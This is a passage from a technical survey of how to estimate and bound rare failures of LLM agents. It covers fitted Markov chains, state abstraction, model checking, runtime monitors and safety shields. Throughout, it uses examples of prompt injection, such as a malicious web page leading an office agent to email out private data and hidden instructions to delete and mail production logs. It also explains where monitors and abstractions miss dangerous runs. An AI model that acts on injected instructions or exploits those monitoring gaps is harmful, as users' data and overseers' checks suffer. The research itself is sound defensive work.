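*Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests a similar check for fitted chains. If an agent succeeds in half of its runs and the runs are independent, two runs of the same task should both succeed a quarter of the time. If both succeed half the time, the agent must always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others, so a single chain fitted to all the tasks would describe none of them correctly.

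None of these tests can find a dependence that does not show in the labels. Suppose that 1% of the office agent's runs that open private data do so on the instructions of a malicious web page. When these runs leave that state, they always start a draft to an outsider, and all other runs finish. The labelled traces have the same distribution as before, so they pass every test. The chain gives each run that holds private data a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, which is right on average, but the true chance is 1 in 100 for the manipulated runs and zero for the rest.

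Real errors can also remain hidden for a long time. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through a run, and its symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later. In one run from another project, an agent that needed information from a colleague renamed its own account after him, sent the question to someone else and spent its last 81 turns waiting for an answer. A Markov chain with a state such as "waiting for a reply" would group this agent with one whose message had gone to the right person.

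### Fits to real traces

The later *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) fitted chains to twelve public datasets of agent traces, one of them synthetic, from tasks that include coding, web browsing and customer service. The researchers labelled each step by the kind of action the agent had just taken, such as searching or editing a file, which gave chains of 7 to 43 states. This required no clustering, and each chain took a fraction of a second to build.

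On five of the datasets, knowing the last action reduced the average uncertainty about the next one from 2.44 bits to 0.93, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A method that also used up to five earlier actions reduced it to 0.78, so the first-order chain omits some useful history. The exception was ATBench, the only dataset with safety labels, where the longer history made predictions slightly worse (1.31 bits instead of 1.24).

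Cho and colleagues also trained a classifier on features from the chains to predict which runs would fail. On ATBench, it scored a randomly chosen unsafe run above a randomly chosen safe one 89% of the time. About half of the ATBench runs were unsafe, and 84.3% of runs by the coding agent SWE-agent failed at their task, so these results concern common failures.

Their method is poorly suited to rare ones, because it deletes any transition that occurs only once in the data unless the state has no other exit. This removes one-off digressions, but it would also delete the only failure in 100,000 runs of the office agent. Cho and colleagues calculate how many traces are needed to observe all r transitions at least once with probability 1 − δ, if each appears in at least a fraction p<sub>min</sub> of traces:

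$$n\ge\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

For the 51 transitions of SWE-agent, with p<sub>min</sub> = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 693 traces. If the rarest transition appeared in 1 run in 100,000, the formula would give about 693,000 traces, and many of the fits would contain that transition only a few times.

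## How a very large state space is reduced, and what the reduction loses

To fit a Markov chain, a tester has to sort an agent's exact states into a small number of control states, using a rule called a state abstraction. A poor abstraction can make the chain's estimated failure rate wrong by a factor of 100, no matter how many traces the tester collects.

### The number of possible histories

If a model has 100,000 possible tokens, a history of 100,000 tokens can take

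$$(10^5)^{100{,}000}=10^{500{,}000}$$

different forms. This counts only text. Each form can occur with many different conditions of the agent's files, mailboxes and outside services, so the number of exact states is larger still.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) shows that a language model is a Markov chain whose states are all the texts that fit in its context window (the most text it can read at once). At each step the model adds a token, and once the window is full it also drops the oldest one. The researchers built a toy model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a three-token window. It had only 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, so they could obtain its whole transition matrix by prompting it with every possible text. For GPT-3, they count about 10<sup>9632</sup> possible transitions, compared with 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens of training text.

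Most strings of tokens are gibberish that no agent would produce. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful texts as Tb<sup>K−1</sup>, where T is the number of tokens, K is the length of the window and b is the number of tokens that can sensibly come next. Even if b were only 2, there would be about 10<sup>30,108</sup> meaningful histories of 100,000 tokens, which is still unmanageable.

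Exact states almost never repeat once runs have diverged. In a Markov chain fitted to exact states, nearly every state would have only one observed transition, with an estimated probability of 1. The chain would still reproduce the observed failure rate, as a fitted chain does however the states are labeled, but it could only generate runs that were already recorded.

### Ways of merging states

In one approach, an expert lists yes/no facts that matter for safety. For the office agent, these might be whether it has read private data, whether it has a draft addressed to an outsider, and whether that draft contains private text. With n facts, the model has up to 2<sup>n</sup> control states, which is 8 for three facts and more than a million for twenty. The expert can delete combinations that cannot occur, such as a draft containing private text that the agent has never read.

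Another approach uses ordered levels that can only rise during a run. In the labels of Dhodapkar and Pishori, for example, a run that read a password forty steps ago is still at the credentials level. This keeps some of the run's history in the label while adding few states, since a scale of five levels has only five possible values, whereas five separate yes-or-no facts have 32 combinations. It also loses information, because the level stays the same if the agent's harness replaces the history with a summary that omits the password, even though the agent may no longer be able to leak it.

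Software can also do the grouping. In *ATLAS* (2026), a language model sorts similar actions and observations into broader categories, and an algorithm then learns a probabilistic automaton from the relabelled traces. TraceToChain, the program from *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, uses a statistical method called Ward clustering instead. This method starts with many small groups and repeatedly merges the two whose union adds least to the total squared distance between steps and the centre of their group. Merging groups of n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> steps, with centres a distance d apart, adds

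$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,d^2.$$

If one group is much smaller than the other, this is roughly the size of the smaller group times d<sup>2</sup>, so merging a rare state adds little. In a million runs of the office agent, Working has 10 million steps, Has private data has 1 million and Draft to outsider has 10,000. If the three centres were equally far apart, merging Draft to outsider into Has private data would add about 1/92 as much as merging Has private data into Working. Clustering would therefore tend to merge the state closest to failure first, unless its steps were very different from the other steps.

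A fourth source of control states is the agent's own program. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani and colleagues classify agents by what their programs let them remember between steps. One example is a booking agent whose program stores only a destination, a date and a budget, each from a fixed list, and moves through stages such as asking for the date, confirming and booking, so it has finitely many control states. With 50 destinations, 365 dates and 10 budget ranges, and allowing each entry to be blank, there are about 205,000 combinations of entries. Recording only whether each entry is filled reduces them to eight, which is enough to ask how often the agent books a flight without confirmation.

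If the booking agent can interrupt one task to start another and later return to it, its program needs a stack of unfinished tasks, which can grow without limit. Algorithms exist for analysing such models too. An agent that can write notes freely and reread them in any order has no such model in general, and no algorithm can answer some questions about it in every case (they are undecidable). A tester then has to limit the number of steps or merge states. The number of states also multiplies when several agents work together. Ten office agents that could affect one another, with five control states each, would have 5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 million, joint control states.

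Koohestani and colleagues consider an abstraction exact if any two situations with the same label allow the same moves, even if the probabilities of those moves differ. For example, an agent that opened a payroll file for its user and one that did so on the instructions of a malicious page may both be able to email it out, but with very different probabilities. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that the model's context is also a form of memory, and that their results require it to contain nothing relevant to the agent's decisions beyond what the program is supposed to store. An agent that rereads its whole conversation at every step will usually violate this condition.

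### When merging is exact

The exact condition for merging states in a Markov chain is called lumpability. Let P<sub>ij</sub> be the probability of moving from state i to state j. A grouping is lumpable if, for every two groups A and B and any two states i and i′ in A,

$$\sum_{j\in B}P_{ij}=\sum_{j\in B}P_{i'j}.$$

All states in a group must have the same probability of moving to any given other group. The merged chain is then a Markov chain, and its probabilities are correct whichever state the agent starts in. Suppose the office agent's Working state consists of reading mail and reading files. If each has a 0.01 chance per step of leading to private data and a 0.09 chance of finishing, merging them does not change the failure probability.

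Merging "Has private data" with "Draft to outsider" breaks the condition, because a run with an open draft sends it with probability 0.001 per step, while a run that only holds private data can't fail at its next step. In a million runs with the expected counts, the merged state has 1,010,000 transitions, of which 910,000 stay in the merged state, 99,990 go to "Done" and 10 go to "Sent". The merged chain therefore gives every run in this state, with or without an open draft, a 1 in 10,000 chance of eventually failing.

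| Quantity | True value | Merged chain |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of a run | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failure probability within 10 steps | 0.07 in 100,000 | 0.26 in 100,000 |
| Chance of failure once a draft is open | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Increase caused by the new email template | 100% | 1% |

The overall failure probability is still correct, but the other three answers are wrong. The merged chain allows a run to fail after two departures instead of three, so it overestimates early failures. It underestimates the danger of an open draft by a factor of 100. The template in the last row, which takes the agent straight from Working to a draft, doubles the true failure probability, but the merged chain treats it as just another way of reaching private data.

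A monitor based on the merged chain could not pick out the dangerous runs either. To catch the ten failures in a day's million runs, it would have to pause all 100,000 that reach private data, instead of only the 1,000 that open a draft.

Testing for this mistake takes about as much data as observing the failure. A tester can record whether a draft is open at each step and compare the transitions of the two kinds of step. Apart from sending the draft, the two kinds behave almost identically, and both finish with probability 0.099. In 10,000 runs, only about 100 steps have an open draft, and the chance that any of them sends it is about 10%, so the comparison would nearly always support the merge.

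### Splitting a state when the data contradict it

A tester can also start with a few broad states and divide them when the traces show they are too broad. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents. At every tool call, its program records chosen variables, such as the number of files written or whether the tests have passed. It then builds a decision tree of yes/no questions about these variables, and each leaf is a control state.

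The program chooses each question by information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty about which tool the agent will call next. If B is a set of recorded steps, a question splits it into B<sub>0</sub> and B<sub>1</sub>, and H is the uncertainty in bits, the gain is

$$H(B)-\frac{|B_0|}{|B|}H(B_0)-\frac{|B_1|}{|B|}H(B_1).$$

The program stops splitting states when no further split would reach the minimum gain, which prevents it from creating states based on chance patterns in a small set of traces.

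A model checker, which computes probabilities from an explicit model, then looks for paths to failure in the fitted model. If no recorded trace followed a path it finds, the path may be a product of merging, so the design splits a state where the path departs from the traces. This follows counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a long-established method in software verification. The January 2026 prototype builds the tree and the model and computes probabilities, but the researchers left splitting for future work.

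They tried the prototype on an agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 ordinary traces and 1,000 with artificial anomalies. It detected runs with an unusual length or an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it also raised many false alarms about the balance. They attribute the false alarms to states that were too broad, which the missing step should correct.

Information gain is a poor guide to rare failures, however. Suppose the program starts with the office agent's private-data and draft steps merged, and measures uncertainty about the agent's next move (stay, draft, send or finish) instead of its next tool. That uncertainty is about 0.48 bits. Asking whether a draft is open reduces it by only 0.00008 bits, because open drafts are rare and almost never lead to a send. If the program required a gain of at least 0.001 bits to split a state, it would leave the two steps merged,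 even though the question separates a 1 in 100 risk of failure from a 1 in 10,000 risk.

Treating an unobserved path as suspicious can also remove a correct warning. For example, the chain's risk of 1 in 5,000 for runs that had opened a customer list depended on a path that no recorded run had followed to the end. The refinement step could treat this path as unsupported and split the drafts by their origin. The new state for drafts from these runs would contain no failures, so its estimated risk would be zero.

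### ProbGuard, from facts to a monitor

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, built a monitor that uses facts chosen by experts. For a household robot, it works as follows:

1. An expert writes a safety rule, such as that the agent must not be away from the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The rule supplies three facts: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.
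2. The program records runs of the agent, labels each step with these facts and counts the transitions. It adds one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, including those never observed. In one example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 transitions, or 16.85%.
3. A model checker calculates the probability of never reaching the unsafe state from each control state.
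4. During a run, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold. It either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

The lookup took less than 50 milliseconds with 32 control states. The researchers tested the monitor on a GPT-4o-mini agent doing simulated household tasks, and fitted the chains to 30 traces per task.

| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed |
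|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the run below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stops the run below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the run below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stops the run below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting reduced unsafe outcomes by 38 percentage points and completed tasks by 49 points, so it seems to have stopped more tasks that would have gone well than tasks that would have gone wrong. Warning the agent worked better, reducing unsafe outcomes by 27 points and completed tasks by 12. The review by Dantas and colleagues describes that 27-point drop as a 65.37% cut in unsafe actions. But without a monitor, the shares of unsafe outcomes and completed tasks add up to 100%, so the figures appear to count whole tasks, not single actions.

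To show that the method does not depend on how the monitored system makes decisions, Wang, Wei and colleagues also applied it to Apollo, a self-driving system that uses neural networks and hand-written rules but no language model. In each of seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, the monitor warned beforehand. With a threshold of 0.3, which caused no false alarms on safe drives, four warnings came at least six seconds ahead and three came less than a second ahead. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which the false-alarm rate was 100%, compared with 75% at 0.5.

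Some traffic laws depend on time, which the facts do not record. For example, a car must start moving within ten seconds of a green light if the road is clear. The researchers add a countdown of 100 steps, each a tenth of a second, which multiplies the number of states by 103 (the 101 values of the countdown, plus "no obligation" and "violated"). These states need no extra traces, because the countdown follows a fixed rule. But using the chain also means assuming that the car is as likely to start moving after nine seconds as after one.

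### How many traces the guarantee needs

Wang, Wei and colleagues calculate how many traces would ensure, with 95% confidence, that the chain's probability of a violation is within 0.1 of the true value. For the one probability that the monitor uses, estimated from raw frequencies without smoothing, they give a range of 185 to 1,016 traces. The lower figure is the same as the standard Hoeffding bound for a direct count with error ε and confidence 1 − δ:

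$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{\ln 40}{0.02}\approx 185$$

A stronger guarantee, which uses smoothing, covers a whole class of properties at once. It must limit how much small errors in single transitions add up over a run. If the office agent's chance of failing at each step in Working were wrong by η, its failure probability would be wrong by about 10η, because a run spends ten steps there. The conditioning number measures this amplification, and the number of observations needed grows with its square.

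In the household chains, the conditioning number was between 1 and 481, and the stronger guarantee needed between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The driving chains stay in the same state at more than 99.9% of steps and move between states with a probability below 1 in 100,000, so small errors have a long time to accumulate. Their conditioning number was between 10 million and 100 million, so its square is at least 10<sup>14</sup>, which makes the stronger guarantee impractical.

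The monitors in the experiments used only 30 traces for each chain. The Hoeffding bound guarantees only that a failure rate estimated by directly counting 30 runs is within 0.25 of the true rate. The researchers chose this small number to test whether the warnings would be useful with realistic amounts of data, and they do not claim to have certified the chains. With so few traces, smoothing adds about 3 percentage points to a run's estimated failure probability for each state that could lead directly to the unsafe one. An error of that size is tolerable when 40% of runs are unsafe, but not when one in 100,000 is.

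A tolerance of 0.1 is far too wide for a rare failure, since an estimate of zero for the office agent would satisfy it. Reducing the tolerance to 1 in a million, a tenth of the agent's failure probability, raises the Hoeffding bound to 1.8 trillion runs. Direct sampling needs about 38 million runs to reach this accuracy with 95% confidence. The bound is so much larger because it doesn't account for how little the count of a rare event varies.

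The guarantee also assumes that the agent is a Markov chain on the chosen control states. Wang, Wei and colleagues state that it does not cover errors from an inadequate abstraction. If a tester merged the office agent's private-data and draft states, more traces would only bring the estimate for an open draft closer to 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times too low. The proof that a fitted chain reproduces the observed failure rate does not help, because it applies to whole runs and a monitor needs the risk partway through one.

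### The trade-off between detail and data

More control states can describe an agent's behaviour better, but they leave fewer observations for each state. Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted their main chain to 2,375 transitions. A table covering all 60 combinations of data, tools and reversibility would have had 3,600 entries, more than the number of observed transitions, although many of those entries would represent impossible transitions because levels cannot fall. Merging the combinations into five risk levels reduced the table to 25 entries.

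The shortage is worst in the states closest to failure. A million runs of the office agent contain only ten failures and 10,000 steps with an open draft. If a tester distinguishes the drafts by ten more yes/no facts, such as whether the outsider is a customer, there are 1,024 kinds of draft, with about ten steps each on average. The ten failures can fall into at most ten kinds, so the chain will give at least 99% of the kinds a zero chance of being sent at the next step.

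A simple calculation shows when dividing a state is worthwhile. Suppose a state contains two equally common kinds of situation, with failure rates of 1 + d and 1 − d times the average, and the traces contain k failures from that state. A single estimate for both kinds has a squared error, relative to the average rate, of about d<sup>2</sup> + 1/k, where d<sup>2</sup> comes from ignoring the difference and 1/k from chance. Separate estimates remove the d<sup>2</sup>, but each uses only about half the failures, so the average squared error is 2/k. Dividing the state therefore reduces the error only if

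$$d^2>\frac{1}{k}.$$

With ten failures, d must exceed 0.32, so one kind of situation must be nearly twice as dangerous as the other. With 100 failures, a ratio of about 1.2 is enough. With one failure, no difference is large enough, so the tester does better by keeping the kinds together even if one of them causes nearly all the failures.

This trade-off affects estimates for particular states, step limits and changes to the agent, but not the overall failure rate estimated from complete runs without smoothing.

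### Sampling without a list of states

Direct sampling avoids the problem because the running agent carries its exact state from step to step, so no one has to describe or list the other possible states. Splitting and importance sampling can use control states to choose where to concentrate sampling. A poor choice of control states increases the computation they need but does not bias the estimate.

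Suppose a tester using splitting does not recognise an open draft as a separate stage. The office agent then has two stages, with chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000. Estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 2 million partial runs, 32 times as many as with all three stages, but the estimate is still right on average. Using the same two groups as the states of a Markov chain would avoid those runs but introduce the errors in the table above.

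However, sampling requires a way to run the agent, including the model, its tools and a safe copy of its environment. A chain can be built from logs alone, even for an agent that the tester can't run. A chain is also much faster to use during a live run. To estimate the 1 in 100 risk of an open draft with a relative error of 10%, a monitor would have to start about 9,900 copies of the run from that point, which would take about 99,000 steps before the agent could make its next move. Looking up the risk in a chain takes milliseconds, but the result is right only if the chain has a separate state for an open draft.

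## Model checking and guaranteed upper bounds

A monitor that looks up a risk in milliseconds needs a program to calculate that risk beforehand. A probabilistic model checker calculates it from an explicit model and a precisely stated property, covering every path through the model, including paths that no recorded run has followed. Related algorithms calculate an upper bound on the failure probability that allows for errors in the estimated transitions.

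### Stating a property and checking it

The model is a Markov chain, or a Markov decision process if some moves are choices without fixed probabilities, such as an attacker's. The property is a formula in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced in 1994. For the office agent, the formula

$$P_{\le 0.01}\,[\,F\ \text{sent}\,]$$

means that a run eventually (F) reaches a state labelled "sent" with a probability of at most 0.01. Writing F<sup>≤30</sup> instead of F counts only failures within 30 steps. Another operator, G, means "always" and expresses rules that must hold at every step.

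PRISM and Storm are two programs that check such formulas. Both read models in the PRISM language, in which each command gives a condition and the possible next states with their probabilities. If the numbers 0 to 4 stand for Working, Has private data, Draft to outsider, Sent and Done, four commands describe the office agent:

```
[] s=0  -> 0.90:(s'=0) + 0.01:(s'=1)  + 0.09:(s'=4);
[] s=1  -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.001:(s'=2) + 0.099:(s'=4);
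[] s=2  -> 0.90:(s'=2) + 0.001:(s'=3) + 0.099:(s'=4);
[] s>=3 -> (s'=s);
```

The checker gives every state s an unknown x<sub>s</sub>, the probability of eventually reaching the failure. It sets x<sub>s</sub> to 1 in the failure state and to 0 in states that cannot lead there. For all others it solves

$$x_s=\sum_{s'}P_{ss'}\,x_{s'}$$

These are the same linear equations that the fundamental matrix solves, and their solution for Working is 0.00001. The checker compares this value with the threshold and reports that the formula holds. With a threshold of 1 in a million, it would report a violation.

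In a decision process, each available action a has its own transition probabilities, and the checker looks for the worst choice:

$$x_s=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{s'}$$

Suppose an outsider can decide, at every step in which the office agent holds private data, whether to show it a hidden instruction. The instruction raises the agent's per-step chance of opening a draft from 0.001 to 0.02 and lowers its chance of finishing to 0.08. The worst-case failure rate is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 20 per 100,000 runs, and the best case is still 1 per 100,000. No strategy the outsider follows can push the rate outside this range.

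For decision processes, checkers often start with a value of 1 for the failure state and 0 for every other state, then apply the equation repeatedly. After h rounds, the values are the probabilities of failing within h steps, so stopping too soon underestimates the probability of ever failing.

### An exact answer about the model

Apart from rounding, a model checker's answer is exact for the model it is given. The answer holds for the agent only if the states, probabilities and formula are right. For example, a checker given the merged chain of the office agent would report that fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs with an open draft fail, when the true figure is 1 in 100.

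The formula can also be wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. The translations were valid in form 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. A checker can correctly verify a mistranslated requirement and give false assurance. For the office agent, a formula about sent emails would miss files shared through a public link.

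### Asking a language model for its moves

A tester can query the language model for its action in every state instead of estimating transitions from traces. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a program that does this, starting from a decision process that describes the environment. The program turns the starting state into a prompt, reads an action from the model's reply and adds every state that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left, then passes the resulting Markov chain of reachable states to Storm.

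They tested five small open models on three simulated tasks, and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

| Task and failure | States reached | Time to build and check | Failure probability | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel | 6 to 11 | 5 to 34 seconds | 1 for three models, 0 for two | 0 |
| Walker on a frozen lake falls into water | 4 to 17 | 0.5 seconds to 4.2 hours | 0.96 to 0.98 for four models, 0 for one | 0.18 |
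| Stock trader goes bankrupt | 48 to 691 | 8 seconds to 11 minutes | 0.15 for one model, 0 for three | 0 |

The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, did not finish the trading task within five hours. It writes out its reasoning before answering, and it also took the 4.2 hours on the lake task. Nearly all the time went to generating replies rather than to model checking.

The single zero on the lake is exact but unhelpful. Mistral 7B never fell into the water because it never got near the goal. It reached only four states, and any route from the start to the goal crosses at least seven cells.

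The method requires the language model's decision to depend only on the present state, so each prompt describes the current position and leaves out the history. The researchers also fixed the random seeds, so the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and all the randomness in the result comes from the environment. With a fixed seed, the office agent would make the same move at every visit to Working, so its failure would be either impossible or certain. Most likely it would stay in Working forever, and the checker would report a failure probability of 0.

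### Checking a tree of possible texts

A program can also use the model's token probabilities to build a chain whose states are texts. Each state then holds the whole history, but there are far too many texts to list. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a program that builds only part of the chain. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches α or it has k tokens, and it stops after L steps. On 153 sample prompts, the three most likely tokens covered more than 90% of the probability on average for Google's Gemma models.

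One test measured the probability that text continuing "The player won because" would lean towards male terms within five tokens. With α = 0.8 and k = 15, the tree for Mistral 7B had 255,085 states and took 6.4 hours to build and another 6.9 hours to check. The resulting probability was 0.0365. In a smaller test with two tokens, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the tree for Gemma 2B from 499 states to 9,637 and the result from 0.004 to 0.005.

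Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, use such trees to estimate how likely a model is to comply with a harmful request. They follow at most two tokens per step for eight steps, so a tree has at most 256 complete branches and 511 texts in all. A second language model labels each complete branch as harmful or safe. Their program works back from the ends of the branches to the prompt, averaging the values of the retained next texts, weighted by their probabilities. It doesn't need Storm, and it queries the model for a whole level of the tree at once, so it takes eight rounds of queries.

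They tested four open models on 100 harmful requests. All four refused every request when set to always choose the most likely token. The trees gave a harmful probability of 0.211 for Mistral 7B and 0.002 to 0.004 for the other three. To check these estimates, they sampled 100 replies to each of 540 prompts per model and judged them with a different classifier. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.53 to 0.73. The trees are therefore useful for finding which prompts are more dangerous, but this check does not show that the probabilities are accurate. The label is also partly a guess about how the reply would continue, because eight tokens are only a few words.

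### How the discarded probability enters the bound

Both tree methods send the probability of the discarded tokens to a separate absorbing state, which Kapoor and colleagues call "unknown", and leave the other probabilities unchanged. Let p<sub>tree</sub> be the failure probability found in the tree and u the probability of entering the unknown state before a failure. Any of the discarded texts might have failed, or none of them, so the true probability p of failing within L tokens satisfies

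$$p_{\text{tree}}\le p\le p_{\text{tree}}+u$$

The results above are the lower ends of such ranges. If each of L steps keeps at least a fraction α of the probability, the retained branches carry at least α<sup>L</sup> in total, so the discarded probability u is at most 1 − α<sup>L</sup>. In LLMChecker's test of Mistral, this limit is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 0.67, so the true probability could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.71. For the eight-token trees, α is 0.99 and the limit is 0.08.

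Kapoor and colleagues point out that the limit fails whenever the cap of k tokens takes effect before the retained probability reaches α. This could happen often with only two tokens per step. If the two most likely tokens covered 80% of the probability at each step, u would be 83%. Instead of relying on the limit, a program can add up the probability it actually discarded.

The method works worst for rare failures, because they depend on the unlikely moves it discards. Suppose a tester applies the same rule to the office agent's moves, with α = 0.99. In Working, the probabilities of staying put and finishing add up to exactly 0.99, so the program discards the move to private data. The remaining model contains only Working and Done, so its failure probability is 0. The agent takes the discarded move in a tenth of all runs, so the upper end of the range is 10%. The range from 0 to 10% contains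 the true value of 1 in 100,000 but is too wide to be useful.

Keeping more tokens is impractical for whole runs, because even two choices per token would give too many histories to list.

### Worst cases over uncertain transitions

A tester who fits a chain to traces has only uncertain estimates of the transition probabilities. In 1,000 runs, the office agent takes only about ten steps with an open draft, and it most likely sends no draft in any of them. With no sends in ten steps, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.26 on the probability of sending at each step, although the true value is 0.001.

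Ten steps also give little information about how often a draft ends harmlessly. In the worst case consistent with the data, the agent sends nearly every draft. Even if the tester knew the exact probabilities of the first two stages, the bound on the failure probability would be close to 0.1 × 0.01 × 1, or 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate.

A general method puts a confidence set around each row of the transition matrix and calculates the worst case over all the sets together. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, use all the distributions whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most

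$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

Here n is the number of observed transitions in the row, k the number of possible next states, and R the number of rows. With probability at least 1 − δ, every set contains its true row. To find the worst case, a program moves up to β/2 of each row's probability from the safest next states to the most dangerous one, then solves the reachability equations as before.

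The table applies this to the office agent with δ = 0.05 and three rows, each with three possible next states. The counts are assumed to be as close as possible to their expected values.

| Complete runs | 95% limit from counting failures, per 100,000 | Worst case over the confidence sets, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 million | 1.7 | 52 |
| 100 million | 1.1 | 3.2 |

With 1,000 runs, the worst-case failure probability is 15%, 50 times the rule-of-three limit for the same runs. The gap is partly because the program takes the worst case in every row at once. A larger part comes from the width of the sets, which depends on the number of observations but not on how rare a transition is.

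Limits designed for rare events give much tighter upper bounds. The 62,000 partial runs of the splitting test contain about 207,000 steps from each of the three states. With that data, the confidence sets give a bound of 31 per 100,000, while exact binomial limits on the three stage probabilities give about 1.4 per 100,000. Both calculations rely on the Markov assumption, but the direct count does not.

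### A bound for any controller

Direct counting is better for bounding the failure rate of one fixed agent, but a developer who replaces the language model has to start counting again. Baheri and Wei address this by modelling the environment instead of the agent. Each row of their transition matrix describes what happens after a certain kind of tool call in a certain control state. The language model, which they call the controller, may choose its calls in any way.

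A filter, or shield, sits between the controller and its tools and lists the permitted actions in each control state. The bound requires four assumptions:

- The control state and the action determine the probabilities of the next control state, and earlier history makes no difference.
- Harm is irreversible, so the unsafe states are absorbing.
- The controller can always halt, which ends the run safely and hands control to a person.
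- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever controller takes it.

An engineer must also list every possible outcome of each action. Extra outcomes only loosen the bound, but a missing one can make it wrong.

Let D(s) be the permitted actions in state s, and C<sub>s,a</sub> the confidence set for action a. The bound on the probability of harm within k steps is

$$\bar V_k(s)=\max_{a\in D(s)}\ \max_{q\in C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

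The calculation starts with a value of 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. The outer maximum finds the worst permitted action, and the inner maximum finds the worst probabilities that the data allow. Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logged data, no controller that takes only permitted actions exceeds this bound.

Logs complicate the proof because earlier outcomes affect which situations an agent reaches and how often. The researchers therefore fix the number of observations for each row before looking at the data, and use exactly that many. If a row has fewer, its set of possible distributions includes every distribution over the listed outcomes. Shields built from these rows tend to block untried actions that could lead to harm.

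Such a bound cannot estimate the office agent's failure rate, which is low only because the language model rarely chooses to send private data. The worst possible controller would send it at once, so the bound without a shield would be close to 1. A shield that stopped the agent from emailing outsiders once it had read a private file would bring the bound close to 0, but it would also block legitimate emails.

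### Testing the certificate

Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a 49-cell grid, where they could calculate the true worst case. The nine central cells were unsafe, and each move had a 16% chance of slipping. They used 12,000 logged runs of up to 16 steps to build a shield with a certified bound of 0.072, eight times the exact worst case of 0.009. In 100 new datasets at each of two sizes, the true worst case never exceeded the bound.

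The second environment was a simulated file system in which an agent had to get confirmation before changing production files. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never took a harmful route. A shield based on an ordinary fitted model gave the unseen harmful routes a probability of zero, so it certified zero risk and blocked nothing. A hostile controller then caused harm in all 200 repetitions. The shield based on confidence sets blocked 4.2% of state-action pairs, and the same kind of attack never succeeded. A simpler rule, which blocked any pair seen fewer than ten times in the logs, was also safe but blocked 80.2%.

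The researchers then used the same shield, without refitting it, for the scripted agent and six versions of the open Qwen2.5 models. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0 to 84.7% without the shield, and none of the 1,050 episodes with the shield was unsafe. By the rule of three, this result alone puts an upper bound of 0.29% on the average unsafe rate, so it supports the certificate but could not confirm a rate as low as 1 in 100,000.

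The shield also affected how often the agents completed the task. The 7-billion-parameter model's success rate stayed at 55.3% when it always chose the most likely token. The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the shield blocked its premature attempts to change permissions and the model went back to ask for confirmation. The smallest model kept proposing a forbidden action until the program halted it, and never completed the task.

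### Whether the previous state still matters

The results depend on the assumption that the next state is determined only by the current control state and action, with no further effect from history. Baheri and Wei tested this on their logs. For each pair of control state and action with enough data, they compared the distributions of next states after different previous states, and they limited the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

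The researchers found no dependence in any of the 160 testable rows on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the fact that records confirmation, the test rejected 4 of 7 rows. The test can therefore detect a missing fact, but only if the previous state contains some information about it. Looking further back quickly leaves too little data. When the researchers also included the previous action, no row on the grid had enough observations to test. They conclude that the test can rule out a set of facts but can never confirm that one is sufficient.

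They also prove what a small violation would cost. Let η be the largest total difference that history can make to the probabilities of the next state. Over T steps, the bound rises by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\,\eta$$

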